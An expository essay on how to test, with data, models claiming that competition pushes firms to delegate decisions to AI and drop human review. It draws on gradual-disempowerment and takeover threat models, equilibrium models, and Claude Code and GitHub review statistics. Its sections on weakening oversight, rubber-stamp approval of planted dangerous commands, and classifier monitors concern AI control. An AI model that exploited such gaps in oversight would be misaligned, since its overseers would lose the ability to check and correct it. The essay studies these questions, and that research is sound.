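# Testing models of competitive delegation to AI against data

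## What competitive delegation models claim and what a test must measure

Companies and governments increasingly let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make choices that staff used to make, such as which loans to grant, which advertisements to run or which insurance claims to pay. A competitive delegation model is an account, in words or equations, in which rivalry between organizations drives how many of these decisions each one hands over. The usual conclusion is that organizations will hand over more decisions, and check fewer of them, than most would choose if they could all agree to hold back. The idea comes from writing on the long-term risks of AI, where it is one explanation of how people could lose influence over economies and states without any AI system seizing it by force. It is also a claim about what ordinary firms do in ordinary markets, so much of it can be tested with the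 kinds of evidence economists use to study other business practices.

### The claim in its original forms

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the argument in Darwinian terms. Natural selection requires that members of a population differ, that some traits carry over from one generation to the next, and that variants spread at different rates. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions. Imitation is enough to carry traits over, without anything like biological reproduction, so a system can spread when a rival company copies it as well as when the company using it grows.

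Hendrycks makes the claim about oversight in a story that he labels speculative and far from certain. At first people check the AI's outputs carefully. After months or years without a correction, the organization drops the checks "in the name of efficiency". Its instructions to the AI become vaguer, and eventually the AI gets access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. If the systems are good at these tasks, companies and countries that resist will "simply be outcompeted".

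That story involves two different motives. Paying people to check outputs that never need correcting wastes money, which a monopolist would notice as readily as anyone else. What happens to the resisters, however, depends entirely on their having rivals. The claim is hard to test mostly because a test has to separate these motives, and the historical evidence that Hendrycks offers doesn't separate them. He traces a path from the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to deep-learning systems whose reasoning they mostly can't. That trend concerns how developers build AI, and it doesn't show whether the banks and hospitals that use such systems have stopped checking them.

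Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion from a different argument, that human oversight is slow. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, on a scale that people cannot follow. A firm that insists on strict oversight is then at a disadvantage, perhaps one large enough to make it uncompetitive. Other pressures also favor AI. Investors prefer businesses that can expand by copying software to those that have to train staff, and employing people brings wage rules, safety standards and taxes with few equivalents for AI. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to states, which fear falling behind other states.

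These routes lead to somewhat different expectations about where human checks should disappear first. If Hendrycks is right about the mechanism, it should be where the software has a long clean record, whereas if Kulveit and colleagues are right, it should be where speed wins customers, even if the software's record is mediocre.

Competition is also only part of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. One of the paper's lead authors, posting as Raymond D (2025), complained in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* that some readers had taken the paper to be mainly about competitive dynamics. He thinks patterns of influence-seeking already run through society and can do damage without competitive pressure. So even a successful test of competitive delegation can't settle the wider thesis.

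### Adopting AI, delegating a decision, removing review

A hypothetical motor insurer buys software that estimates repair bills from photographs of damaged cars, and a claims adjuster uses the estimates when deciding what to pay. The insurer has adopted AI. A year later, the software sets the payments itself. The insurer has now delegated the decision, meaning that an AI system takes a decision that a person in the organization used to take. But it has kept human review, because an adjuster checks each payment and can stop or change it before it is made. The following year, the insurer removes human review, and payments go out unchecked.

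Competitive delegation models describe the last two steps, but most of the available data measure the first. In a survey on whether firms use AI, this insurer would answer "yes" in all three years.

The natural alternative is to measure the review rate, the share of AI decisions of a given kind that humans review. The rate should be measured separately for each kind of decision because the overall rate can change when the mix of decisions does. Suppose the insurer reviews every injury claim and no windshield claims, and each type makes up half of its business. Its overall review rate is 50 percent. If windshield claims grow to three quarters of the total, the overall rate falls to 25 percent, even though the insurer's review policy hasn't changed. The timing of reviews also matters. Auditing a sample of last month's payments is useful, but it finds mistakes only after customers have been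 paid or refused.

A high review rate can also overstate how much oversight humans provide. An adjuster who approves a file every minute may be reviewing claims in name only. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, collects older psychological research on this problem. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people with an imperfect decision aid did worse than people with no aid. Endsley and Kiris reported in 1995 that operators outside the loop find it harder to detect errors and step in than operators who do the task by hand. Ideally, a study would record how often reviewers change the decision and how often they should have.

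### Four links that can each fail

The full claim is a chain: delegation pays, rivals' delegation adds pressure, firms that hold back shrink or follow, and oversight rules give way.

Whether delegation pays is partly arithmetic. In a made-up example, a human check costs the insurer $30, the software gets 2 percent of claims wrong, an average mistake costs $1,000, and an adjuster catches half the mistakes. Each check then prevents $10 of losses on average, so the insurer saves money by dropping it. For injury claims, where a mistake might cost $10,000, the same check prevents $100 of losses, so the insurer keeps the adjuster. Neither decision depends on what rivals do. A firm that delegates because doing so saves money whatever its competitors do is cutting costs independently, and there may be nothing sinister about that. Collins points to a large body of research, going back to Paul Meehl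 in 1954, in which statistical prediction outperforms human judgment in some domains. Where that holds for insurance claims, customers might be better off without the adjuster.

An insurer has found that human review of injury claims is worth the money. Then a competitor starts paying claims in minutes and cuts its premiums. The insurer loses customers, and review starts to look unaffordable. If it drops review for that reason, this is rival-driven switching, in which a firm delegates because its competitors have done so. The insurer may not need to switch if customers care little about speed or if profit margins are wide enough to absorb the cost. Competition could even favor human review, if enough people will pay extra for an insurer that promises a person will read their claim.

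In these models, firms that resist the pressure to delegate lose market share. Economists call it selection when automating firms (those that have delegated the decisions under study) gain share because they grow faster or fail less often than others. Selection and switching, in which firms change their own practice, can produce the same industry-wide rise in claims processed without human review. Under pure selection, no insurer changes its practice and the cautious ones shrink, while under pure switching, every insurer survives and nearly all of them change. The predicted link between resisting and losing share fails if cautious firms keep their customers. It also weakens if there are reversals, in which automating firms make expensive mistakes and bring the adjusters back.

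All of this can happen only where oversight rules allow it. These are laws, regulations or company policies that require human review or limit delegation. If the law requires a person to approve every refusal of a claim, all domestic insurers bear the same cost, and none can gain an advantage by skipping the review. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on the rules being weakened, either through lobbying or by governments that fear losing business to neighboring countries with laxer rules. Kulveit and colleagues correctly observe that companies building AI have an incentive to push against some forms of regulation, but that incentive doesn't show that their lobbying would get a law repealed.

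### What testing involves

A model has parameters, which are numbers that researchers must set before it can produce output. One might be the fraction of customers an insurer loses each year when a rival pays faster. Calibration means choosing parameter values so that the model's output matches chosen facts. Validation is a harder test that follows calibration and compares the model's output with facts that were not used to choose the values. For example, researchers could calibrate a model on the spread of automated claims up to 2024, then check whether it predicts which insurers lost market share in 2025.

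Identification means that researchers could use the data to distinguish one parameter value, or one explanation, from another. Suppose the share of claims that insurers settle with no human check rises from 10 to 60 percent over five years. A model with strong rivalry and a modest saving per claim can reproduce the rise. So can a model with no rivalry and a large saving that grows as software gets cheaper. Because both models can be calibrated to fit the data, the fit doesn't show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers need a case in which one cause changes and the other doesn't. A region with a single state-owned insurer, able to buy the same software at the same price, would be a start. If that insurer drops review as fast as competing insurers do, rivalry probably has little effect, though state-owned insurers differ from private ones in other ways too.

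To confirm a competitive delegation model, the data would have to show that insurers with the same software, at the same price, drop review by adjusters sooner where their rivals have already dropped it. Insurers that kept review would have to lose customers or drop it too, and regulators would have to relax their sign-off requirements as cheaper competitors appeared elsewhere. Managers would also have to prefer a market in which every insurer kept its adjusters, because otherwise the firms are just adopting a technology they like.

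The claim would be doubtful if review rates held steady for years in competitive markets where the software was demonstrably as good as the staff, or if firms that kept or restored review were no worse off for it. A mixed result also seems quite possible. Review might disappear at the same pace in monopolies and in crowded markets, which would refute the competitive part of the claim even though people would be just as far removed from decisions. The remedy would then have to be different, because an agreement among firms to keep review helps when each fears the others but does little if each would drop review anyway.

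Hendrycks, like Kulveit and colleagues, writes mostly about systems more capable than today's, so a defender of their claims can answer any disappointing result by saying that AI isn't good enough yet. A fair test should therefore use tasks on which software already matches the people who used to do them, and set in advance how many years to allow for the predicted effect to appear.

### How strong is the pressure, and what pushes back?

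Davidson (2025) describes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* as very rough notes on the Kulveit paper. He accepts that competition can push firms and states toward harmful policies, but objects that the paper never gets concrete about how strong this pressure is. He wants to know whether it is stronger than the self-interest that people in charge have in not losing control. He guesses that coordination is not too hard, because governments can regulate companies, and because only a few companies and states lead in AI and they deal with each other repeatedly, which makes a stable bargain possible. He is much more sympathetic to the worry if AI systems do not reliably serve the people who deploy them.

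The insurer example shows how much the strength of competitive pressure matters. If keeping human review makes the insurer shrink by 1 percent a year relative to its rivals, it takes about 69 years to lose half its relative size. Laws, technologies and managements will all have changed several times by then. At 10 percent a year, it takes less than seven years. Davidson found no estimate of this percentage, but anyone with panel data on firms' review rates and sales can try to estimate it.

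Davidson's argument about coordination is weaker for insurers than for the heads of state and AI company chief executives he had in mind. A market may contain dozens of insurers, and their best hope of holding back together is a rule that someone else enforces. A co-author of the Kulveit paper, commenting on Davidson's post, also disputed the picture of a few dozen people steering a large institution, arguing that the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. A test can address part of this disagreement by measuring whether executives who favor keeping review manage to keep it, and how long those executives keep their jobs.

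In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out people who organize against a technology, early choices that are hard to undo, and countries whose institutions take them down different paths. He expects trajectories to branch, reverse or jump once these mechanisms are included. His examples range from the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who bargained over the use of AI in 2023.

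This reading of Kulveit and colleagues is a bit harsh. They do ask whether states, markets and culture could hold one another in check, and they answer that such checks can backfire, for instance when a state that redistributes AI wealth gains leverage over its citizens. So the dispute is about how strong the checks are, which Jedlička doesn't measure either. He offers his historical cases as heuristics and concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

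But his mechanisms do have effects that someone could count. Counter-mobilization should produce new oversight rules, new union contracts and lasting reversals. If countries diverge, their review rates for the same kind of decision should drift apart over time, whereas on the pessimistic account they would fall together. Early choices that prove hard to undo are more difficult to interpret, because they could favor either side. A sign-off requirement that has been in force for twenty years may be difficult to repeal. But Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop investing in human skills that they think machines will soon replace, and an insurer that has trained no adjusters for a decade can't restore human review just because it wants to. A test therefore needs to record what each return to human review cost and how long it took, as well as the number of reversals.

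## Predictions derived from formal models

The motor insurers can take customers from one another and change how they handle claims. Standard equations for both processes have existed for decades, and combining two of them gives a small model of competitive delegation. The model is only an illustration with made-up numbers, but it shows which observations could support the claim about rivalry and which would look the same without rivalry.

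### A model with four parameters

Let x be the share of an industry's output that comes from automating firms. In insurance, x could be the share of premiums that go to companies whose software settles claims with no human check.

The first part of the model is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads when its carriers outbreed the rest. If automating firms' sales grow faster than other firms' sales by σ a year, their market share x rises at the rate σx(1 − x). When σ is 5 percent and the market is evenly split, that is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25 percentage points a year. The share rises more slowly when it is near 0 or 100 percent, because there are either few automating firms to grow or few others left to lose customers.

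The second part is the Bass diffusion model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast sales of durable goods such as televisions. He assumed that some people buy a new product on their own initiative, while others buy it because earlier buyers have. Applied to firms, a fraction m of the remaining market switches to automation each year for its own reasons, and a further fraction bx switches because competitors already have. Finally, a fraction r of the automated share goes back to human review or human decisions each year. Together:

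dx/dt = σx(1 − x) + (m + bx)(1 − x) − rx

The parameter σ measures selection, b measures switching driven by rivals, m measures independent switching, and r measures reversal. A competitive delegation model requires σ or b to be large. If m accounts for nearly all of the change in delegation, firms are cutting costs independently.

### What an adoption curve can't show

Collecting the terms gives

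dx/dt = [m + (σ + b)x](1 − x) − rx

The parameters σ and b now appear only as a sum. If m is 0.02, r is zero and σ + b is 0.4, the automating firms' share rises from zero to 25 percent after five years, 76 percent after ten and 96 percent after fifteen, tracing the S-shaped curve that new technologies often follow. The curve is identical whether σ is 0.05 and b is 0.35, in which case most insurers copy their competitors, or σ is 0.35 and b is 0.05, in which case most of the cautious insurers shrink away.

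Common sense can rule out some combinations, since people in the industry would have noticed if automating insurers were outgrowing the others by 35 percentage points a year. But it can't distinguish a σ of 0.02 from a σ of 0.08, and that difference matters a lot to an insurer deciding whether it can afford to keep its adjusters.

If all four parameters stay constant, a researcher with a perfect record of x could work out m, r and the sum σ + b. Reversal mainly affects where the curve levels off. With the other values as before, the automated share levels off at about 88 percent when r is 0.05 and at about 54 percent when r is 0.2. A law that protects some decisions from automation could also produce a plateau, so a plateau does not by itself show reversal. More years of data would make these estimates more precise but would not separate σ from b.

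Researchers can use records on individual firms to separate the sources of a change in the automated share of a market. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies the Price equation to economic organizations. This formula from evolutionary biology divides the change in an average into selection, which comes from some groups outgrowing others, and change within the groups. The same division works for delegation, where the change within a firm is a switch to automation. Suppose automating insurers collect $40 million of a $100 million market. Over a year their sales grow by 10 percent, to $44 million, while everyone else's stay at $60 million. Selection has raised the automated share from 40 percent to 42.3 percent. If an insurer with $5 million in sales also replaces its adjusters with AI, the share reaches 47.1 percent, and switching accounts for the other 4.8 points.

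As Harré points out, the Price equation involves no assumption about causes. It can't show whether the automating insurers grew because they automated or because they had better managers. It also doesn't separate m from b, since both describe firms that change their own practice.

A good fit to the replicator equation wouldn't establish selection. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) derives a replicator equation for a population whose members don't grow or shrink. At each step, one member reconsiders whether to use AI. The member sometimes tries the alternative at random. Otherwise, they compare payoffs with someone who made the opposite choice and may copy them. Averaged over many members, this copying has the same mathematical form as differences in growth.

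Copying is also ambiguous. An insurer may drop review because it is losing customers to a faster competitor, or because the competitor's experience has convinced it that the software works. Both count as rival-driven switching, but only the first involves the pressure that worries Hendrycks and Kulveit et al. The second doesn't require competition, since an insurer with a local monopoly could also learn that the software works by reading about a company abroad.

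### A falling price can produce the same curve

So far m has been constant, but in practice it probably changes, because AI keeps getting cheaper and better. In the earlier example, a $30 check on an injury claim prevented $100 of losses on average, so the insurer kept the adjuster. If the software's error rate falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the check prevents only $25 of losses and is no longer worth the money, even though no rival has done anything.

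*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) contains a general version of this argument. Under its Theorem 13, if the risk-adjusted cost of AI falls while the costs of human work, the constraints on the organization and the cost of switching stay fixed, the cheapest division of work shifts toward AI or stays the same. None of the theorem's conditions involve competitors. The paper also finds that organizations change in jumps rather than gradually. Insurers with different wages and kinds of claims would jump at different dates, and if most of those dates cluster in the middle of the period, industry-wide use of AI would follow an S-curve.

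In the four-parameter model, this means letting m rise. If σ, b and r are zero and m starts at zero and rises by 2.8 percentage points each year, the automated share is 30 percent after five years, 75 percent after ten and 96 percent after fifteen. With strong rivalry, the shares are 25, 76 and 96 percent. The two curves are too close for any realistic survey to distinguish. A more carefully chosen path for m makes the match exact, so if m can vary freely, the data cannot identify even the sum σ + b, and a modeler can assume either strong rivalry or none.

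Two other predictions from replicator equations depend heavily on the modelers' assumptions and are not evidence about what firms do. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models individuals who use no AI, use it alongside their own skills, or use it as a substitute for them. Under the paper's standard parameters, everyone ends up using AI as a substitute. In *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (2025), AI quickly takes over routine assignments, but the automated share of complex ones falls from 5 percent in 2025 to below 1 percent by 2045. The payoff to people on complex assignments is fixed at 1.2, while the payoff to AI starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.02 a year. At that rate AI needs 35 years to catch up, well beyond the end of the simulation. At 0.05 a year it would catch up in 14 years, and the decline in the automated share of complex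 assignments would reverse.

### The AI Layoff Trap

The four-parameter model also doesn't explain why firms would automate more than they would jointly choose to. One explanation, from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), is that laid-off workers are also customers. In the March 2026 version of their model, each of N identical firms has L tasks and chooses the fraction α to give to AI. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and the model represents the growing difficulty of fitting AI into the rest as a cost that rises with the square of α, scaled by k.

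Each automated task also removes somebody's wage. A fraction η of the lost income comes back through new jobs or government benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's product, so the industry loses ℓ = λ(1 − η)w of sales for each automated task. All firms sell the same quantity at the same price, and the loss therefore falls on them equally, whoever did the automating. Firm i earns a profit of

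πᵢ = Π₀ + L[αᵢ(s − ℓ/N) − (k/2)αᵢ² − (ℓ/N)Σαⱼ]

where Π₀ is its profit before anyone automates and the sum runs over its rivals.

The firm keeps automating until one more task adds nothing to its profit, which happens when s − ℓ/N − kα = 0. It therefore chooses a rate of α = (s − ℓ/N)/k. If all the firms could sign a binding agreement, they would count the whole loss of sales, ℓ, instead of one firm's portion, ℓ/N, and would choose (s − ℓ)/k. The two rates differ by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, as long as both lie between zero and one.

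In a worked example, let w = 1, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and k = 1, so s = 0.7 and ℓ = 0.35. The last column below gives the change in each firm's profit per task, in units of the wage, relative to the case where nobody automates.

| Number of firms | Rate each firm chooses | Rate under a binding agreement | Change in profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | +0.061 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.35 | +0.046 |
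| 10 | 0.665 | 0.35 | +0.012 |
| Very many | close to 0.70 | 0.35 | close to 0 |

Under the agreement, each firm would gain 0.061 per task, regardless of the number of firms. Ten competing firms give up about four fifths of that gain, so their managers would prefer a common limit on automation. This preference is one prediction that a competitive delegation model has to make. An agreement among only some firms has a smaller effect. If five of the ten coordinate, they choose an automation level of 0.525, while the other five stay at 0.665.

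In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, no firm reacts to what its rivals do, although they call the situation an arms race. Rivals' automation lowers a firm's profit by the same amount whatever the firm chooses, so it does not affect the firm's decision. An insurer in this model would automate 66.5 percent of its tasks even if it knew that the other nine would automate none. This corresponds to b being zero in the four-parameter model. Competition matters only because a firm with many rivals bears little of the lost demand that it causes.

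In an extension closer to ordinary rivalry, AI produces more output per task than a worker does. Each firm then expects to gain market share by automating further, but because all firms do so, the gains cancel and only the extra automation remains. Even here, each firm automates to win customers, whether or not its rivals have started automating.

The basic model predicts that firms in more fragmented industries automate more. However, half of the largest possible increase in the automation rate occurs between one firm and two. Between ten firms and fifty, the chosen rate rises only from 0.665 to 0.693. A study would need to include monopolies or near-monopolies to have much chance of detecting the effect.

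The value of λ is a bigger problem. Setting it at 0.5 means that workers spend half their income on their own industry's product. If insurance workers instead spend 3 percent of their income on insurance, which is generous for motor cover alone, ℓ is only 0.021, and the chosen rate is 0.68 for a monopolist and 0.70 for ten competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply, in effect, that layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all of them, so a single-sector model understates the damage. That may well be right for the economy as a whole. But if the lost sales fall mostly on other industries, a monopolist has almost as little reason to hold back as a small firm, and the prediction about fragmented industries largely disappears.

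### Would profits fall?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the trap to show up in data as profits that erode at the same time as mass layoffs. In standard models, by contrast, a technology that cuts costs should raise profits. They base this prediction on a proof that both owners and workers are worse off in the trap than under the binding agreement.

The trouble is that nobody can observe what profits would have been under an agreement that firms never made. What accounts show is whether profits fell below their earlier level. When all firms choose the competitive rate, the change in each firm's profit is

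(Lα/2)[s − ℓ(2 − 1/N)]

With many firms, this is negative only if ℓ is greater than s/2, meaning that lost sales per automated task exceed half the cost saving. In the worked case, ℓ is 0.35 and s is 0.7, so ℓ equals this threshold, and profits stay slightly above their old level for any finite number of firms. The firms automate nearly twice as much as they would jointly choose, but the proposed signature doesn't appear.

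These values are close to the boundary between firms gaining and losing from automation, so small changes can alter the outcome. If workers spend 60 percent of their income in the sector instead of 50, ten firms each end up 0.032 per task worse off than before they automated. If workers still spend 50 percent but recover half of their lost wages instead of 30 percent, each firm ends up 0.076 per task better off, even though it automates 67.5 percent of its tasks when 45 percent would be best for the firms as a group. Rising profits therefore can't refute the model unless someone has first measured λ, the share of income workers spend in the sector, and η, the share of lost wages they recover.

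Falling profits alone wouldn't confirm that AI layoffs had reduced demand, because firms also lose profits and lay people off in a recession. A struggling company may also prefer to tell investors that its job cuts are due to AI. And if competition forces firms to pass their savings from AI on to customers, profits can return to their old level without any loss of demand. To connect the fall in profits to lost wages, a researcher would need to show that sales fell most where the laid-off workers used to shop.

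Layoffs haven't reached the scale that the test requires, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledged in March. Later US figures support this. According to Mint's *Corporate-speak is masking the impact of AI on job losses* (2026), a column from November, companies had cited AI in about 121,400 announced job cuts that year, up from some 54,800 in all of 2025, but the layoff rate was 1 percent of employment, near the low end of its historical range. The column also describes companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave. Wells Fargo's headcount was down about 8 percent in a year, and its chief executive had said that the bank would rely on attrition. Total headcount is the better measure because a test that counts only layoffs would miss these reductions.

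The model is further limited as an account of competitive delegation because it concerns the replacement of workers, and α does not measure human review. An insurer could lay off half of its staff and have the rest check every payment, or it could keep everyone and stop checking. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 paper closer to the subject, in which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that as AI becomes more reliable, giving people an incentive to oversee it well becomes prohibitively expensive. A monopolist would face this cost too, because it arises within a single firm.

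### Measuring who decides

Other theorists have worked on what to measure. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a RAND report, starts from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves.

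Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. When the insurer's software proposes a payment and either of two adjusters can approve it, there are two minimal coalitions, each consisting of the software and one adjuster. Once the insurer removes review, the only minimal coalition is the software alone, so the minimal size drops from two to one and no people are included. The formal end point in the RAND model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice.

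These metrics apply equally to an insurer, a court or a ministry. They also cover some changes that a count of automated decisions would miss, such as giving AI systems a vote alongside people or letting AI choose which options people see. For example, if an insurer's software offers an adjuster only three settlements, all of them low, she still signs every claim, and the insurer's review rate is still 100 percent.

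Formal membership of a coalition is weak evidence of influence, though. An adjuster who approves everything belongs to as many minimal coalitions as one who reads each file. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests more practical signs: how often people override the AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI handles one task or many. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

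In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) model an AI system's control as growing with the number of decisions it makes, the importance of each one, and the number of places where it takes effect. They multiply this by the fraction of decisions that take effect without substantive outside reversal, which is roughly the fraction that no one really reviews. They predict that when organizations make AI easier to deploy without strengthening limits on its authority, more work will start with an AI trigger, machines will originate a larger share of decisions, and people will make substantive interventions less often. In software operations, a researcher could measure how many deployments or repairs AI tools initiate and how often people override them.

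The predictions are testable, and Shu and Wei say that their model still needs calibration. But the model does little to separate the effects of competition from those of ordinary cost-cutting. They write that "under competition" institutions minimize the combined cost of human review, AI work and delay, but a profit-seeking monopolist minimizes the same sum. Falling intervention rates would therefore confirm that people are withdrawing from decisions without showing that competition is the cause.

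An override rate can fall because the software has improved or because the person checking it has become less attentive. If an insurer's software gets 2 percent of claims wrong and an adjuster catches half of the mistakes, she overrides 1 percent of claims. The rate drops to 0.5 percent if the software makes half as many mistakes and she still catches half of them, or if the software stays the same and she catches only a quarter. To find out which has happened, the insurer could slip claims with known errors into her queue and count how many she corrects.

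Shu and Wei's account also implies something about r. As staff and software adapt to the AI, going back becomes more expensive, so reversals should become rarer the longer a firm has been automated. The same pattern could also appear without lock-in, because firms that get bad results probably reverse early, leaving those for which automation works. To tell lock-in from satisfaction, a study would need to find firms that wanted to restore review and see whether they managed it.

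### Observations that could separate the explanations

The table below compares two possible main causes of delegation, rivalry (selection or rival-driven switching) and independent cost saving. It assumes that researchers measure delegation and review separately and compare firms that can buy similar software at a similar price. Both explanations could be partly right, so refuting one here means showing that it can't account for most of the change.

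| Observable | If rivalry is the main cause | If independent cost saving is the main cause | What would refute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a firm drops review | Sooner if its rivals already have | When its own savings justify it, whatever rivals do | Rivalry: no link to rivals' earlier choices. Cost saving: firms follow rivals although their own savings haven't changed |
| Monopolies and competitive markets | Monopolies keep review longer | Review disappears at a similar pace | Rivalry: no difference in pace. Cost saving: monopolies with the same savings keep review for years |
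| Adoption after the price and quality of AI level off | Keeps accelerating until roughly half the market has automated | Slows as the firms with most to gain finish switching | Rivalry: an immediate slowdown. Cost saving: a lasting acceleration |
| Market share of firms that keep review | They shrink, or give up review to avoid shrinking | They may earn less per claim but needn't lose customers | Rivalry: they keep both their customers and their review. Cost saving: automating firms gain share but save nothing once mistakes are counted |
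| Managers' views on a rule requiring every firm to keep review | Many support it, because it removes the disadvantage | Most oppose it, because it raises their costs | Rivalry: firms that dropped review oppose the rule. Cost saving: the same firms ask for it |
| Reversals after expensive mistakes | Rare while rivals stay automated | Common wherever mistakes cost more than review | Rivalry: reversals are just as common among firms with automated rivals. Cost saving: firms leave review off although restoring it would save money at their current sales |
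| Rate at which people intervene | Falls | Falls | Steady rates for years, with software as good as the staff, would count against both |
| Industry profits | Can rise or fall | Can rise, or return to their old level as prices fall | Neither, without separate data on demand and prices |

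## Usage logs and code repositories: how often people still review AI work

Review rates are easier to measure in software than in most other lines of work because programmers' tools record much of the reviewing automatically. The motor insurers in the earlier examples would have to count by hand how often their adjusters check a claim. Programmers increasingly use coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and test the result with limited help from a person. People can approve each action before the agent takes it, and they can read the finished code before it goes into the product. The data on approvals used here come from Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code. The data on finished code come mostly from GitHub, a website where software projects store their code and discuss changes to it.

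### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code originally asked permission before each action unless the user switched the requests off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

Anthropic attributes the rise to growing trust, but adds that some users may have wanted fewer interruptions all along and taken a while to change their settings. The users who reached 750 sessions may also have been keener than others to delegate from the start. The data cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026, so these users averaged about five sessions a day or more.

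Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one uninterrupted stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5 percent for people who have had around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving every step. This is plausible, but they may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. And 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching is also a weaker safeguard than approving, because the user may step in only after the agent has acted. That is fine for an edit to a file on the programmer's own computer, which is easy to undo, but too late if the agent has deleted a customer database.

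Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff at an organization with no competitors would also intervene less if their agent had improved that much.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several paid plans would start in "auto mode" from August 14, 2026. In this mode, a second AI system, called a classifier, checks each action, lets routine ones through and tries to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. An update on October 22 extended the new default to most of the company's Claude apps from the following week, with large organizations to follow later.

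Anthropic's main justification for auto mode is that people were approving 97 percent of permission requests. Another reason is that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, so many users had stopped seeing the requests. Auto mode adds a check for these users. Gusto, a customer named in the post, adopted it because constant requests were pushing its engineers toward turning the checks off.

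Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work, compared with 3 percent of single actions. Some of them probably reject a plan because they changed their minds, not because it contains an error. Still, the gap suggests that people save their attention for larger decisions, much as the insurer kept its adjusters for injury claims and stopped using them for cheaper ones.

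Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. In the same post, it advertises that auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption and that business customers who adopted it produce about 25 percent more finished changes. The usage figures are the company's own, and it chose which ones to publish.

### Recorded review and effective review

An approval rate of 97 percent could mean that nearly all the agent's actions were fine or that hardly anyone was reading the requests. As with the adjuster's override rate, planting known errors can distinguish the two. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, whom it paid through a research vendor to work on a coding task. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was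 about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent once a tester had seen 50 or more requests.

In this experiment, a person approved or refused every command, so an activity log would show a review rate of 100 percent. But people approved about six in seven of the dangerous commands.

The exact percentage may not apply to ordinary work. The testers didn't have their own code at stake, and Anthropic was about to replace manual approval, so it had a reason to publish evidence that manual approval works badly. But the general finding is consistent with the older research on automation that Collins collected. Simon Willison, a programmer who commented on the post, was more worried about other risks, but he also accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe.

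A test of competitive delegation models that measures human review by counting approvals would show a collapse in review under Anthropic's new default. If people had mostly been approving by reflex, much less oversight was lost than the count implies.

### Two counts of unreviewed code

People can review an agent's work by approving its steps as it runs or by checking the result afterwards. Engineers at Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, two of the customers in Anthropic's post, run agents in auto mode and then review what the agents produce. On GitHub, this later review usually happens through a pull request, which is a proposal to change a project's code. Other people can comment on the proposal, ask for corrections or approve it. If the changes are accepted, they are merged into the code.

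A person took part in reviewing only about 16 percent of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests examined in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026). The requests come from AIDev, a public dataset of more than 900,000 requests, and were limited to projects with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. Of the 33,596 requests, 61.4 percent had no recorded review of any kind, and 59 percent of the rest were reviewed only by AI systems.

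Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend. They drew 3,000 projects from a different dataset and collected pull requests up to February 2026 from the 2,860 they could retrieve. Among projects that merged agents' pull requests, the share that merged all of them without human review fell from 34 percent in May 2025 to 13 percent in February 2026. The unreviewed share of all merged agent requests fell from over 50 percent to about 12 percent, slightly below the share for requests written by people, which stayed at about 14 percent.

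Both results can be right, mainly because they cover different projects. Agarwal and colleagues included only projects where both people and agents had submitted requests, while Duma and colleagues did not apply that restriction to their headline figure. In the projects for which Duma and colleagues had both kinds of request, 28.9 percent of agent requests got no review, compared with 34.5 percent of human requests. By subtraction, about 74 percent of agent requests in the other projects got no review. Many of those projects may belong to one person working with an agent, with nobody else to review the requests.

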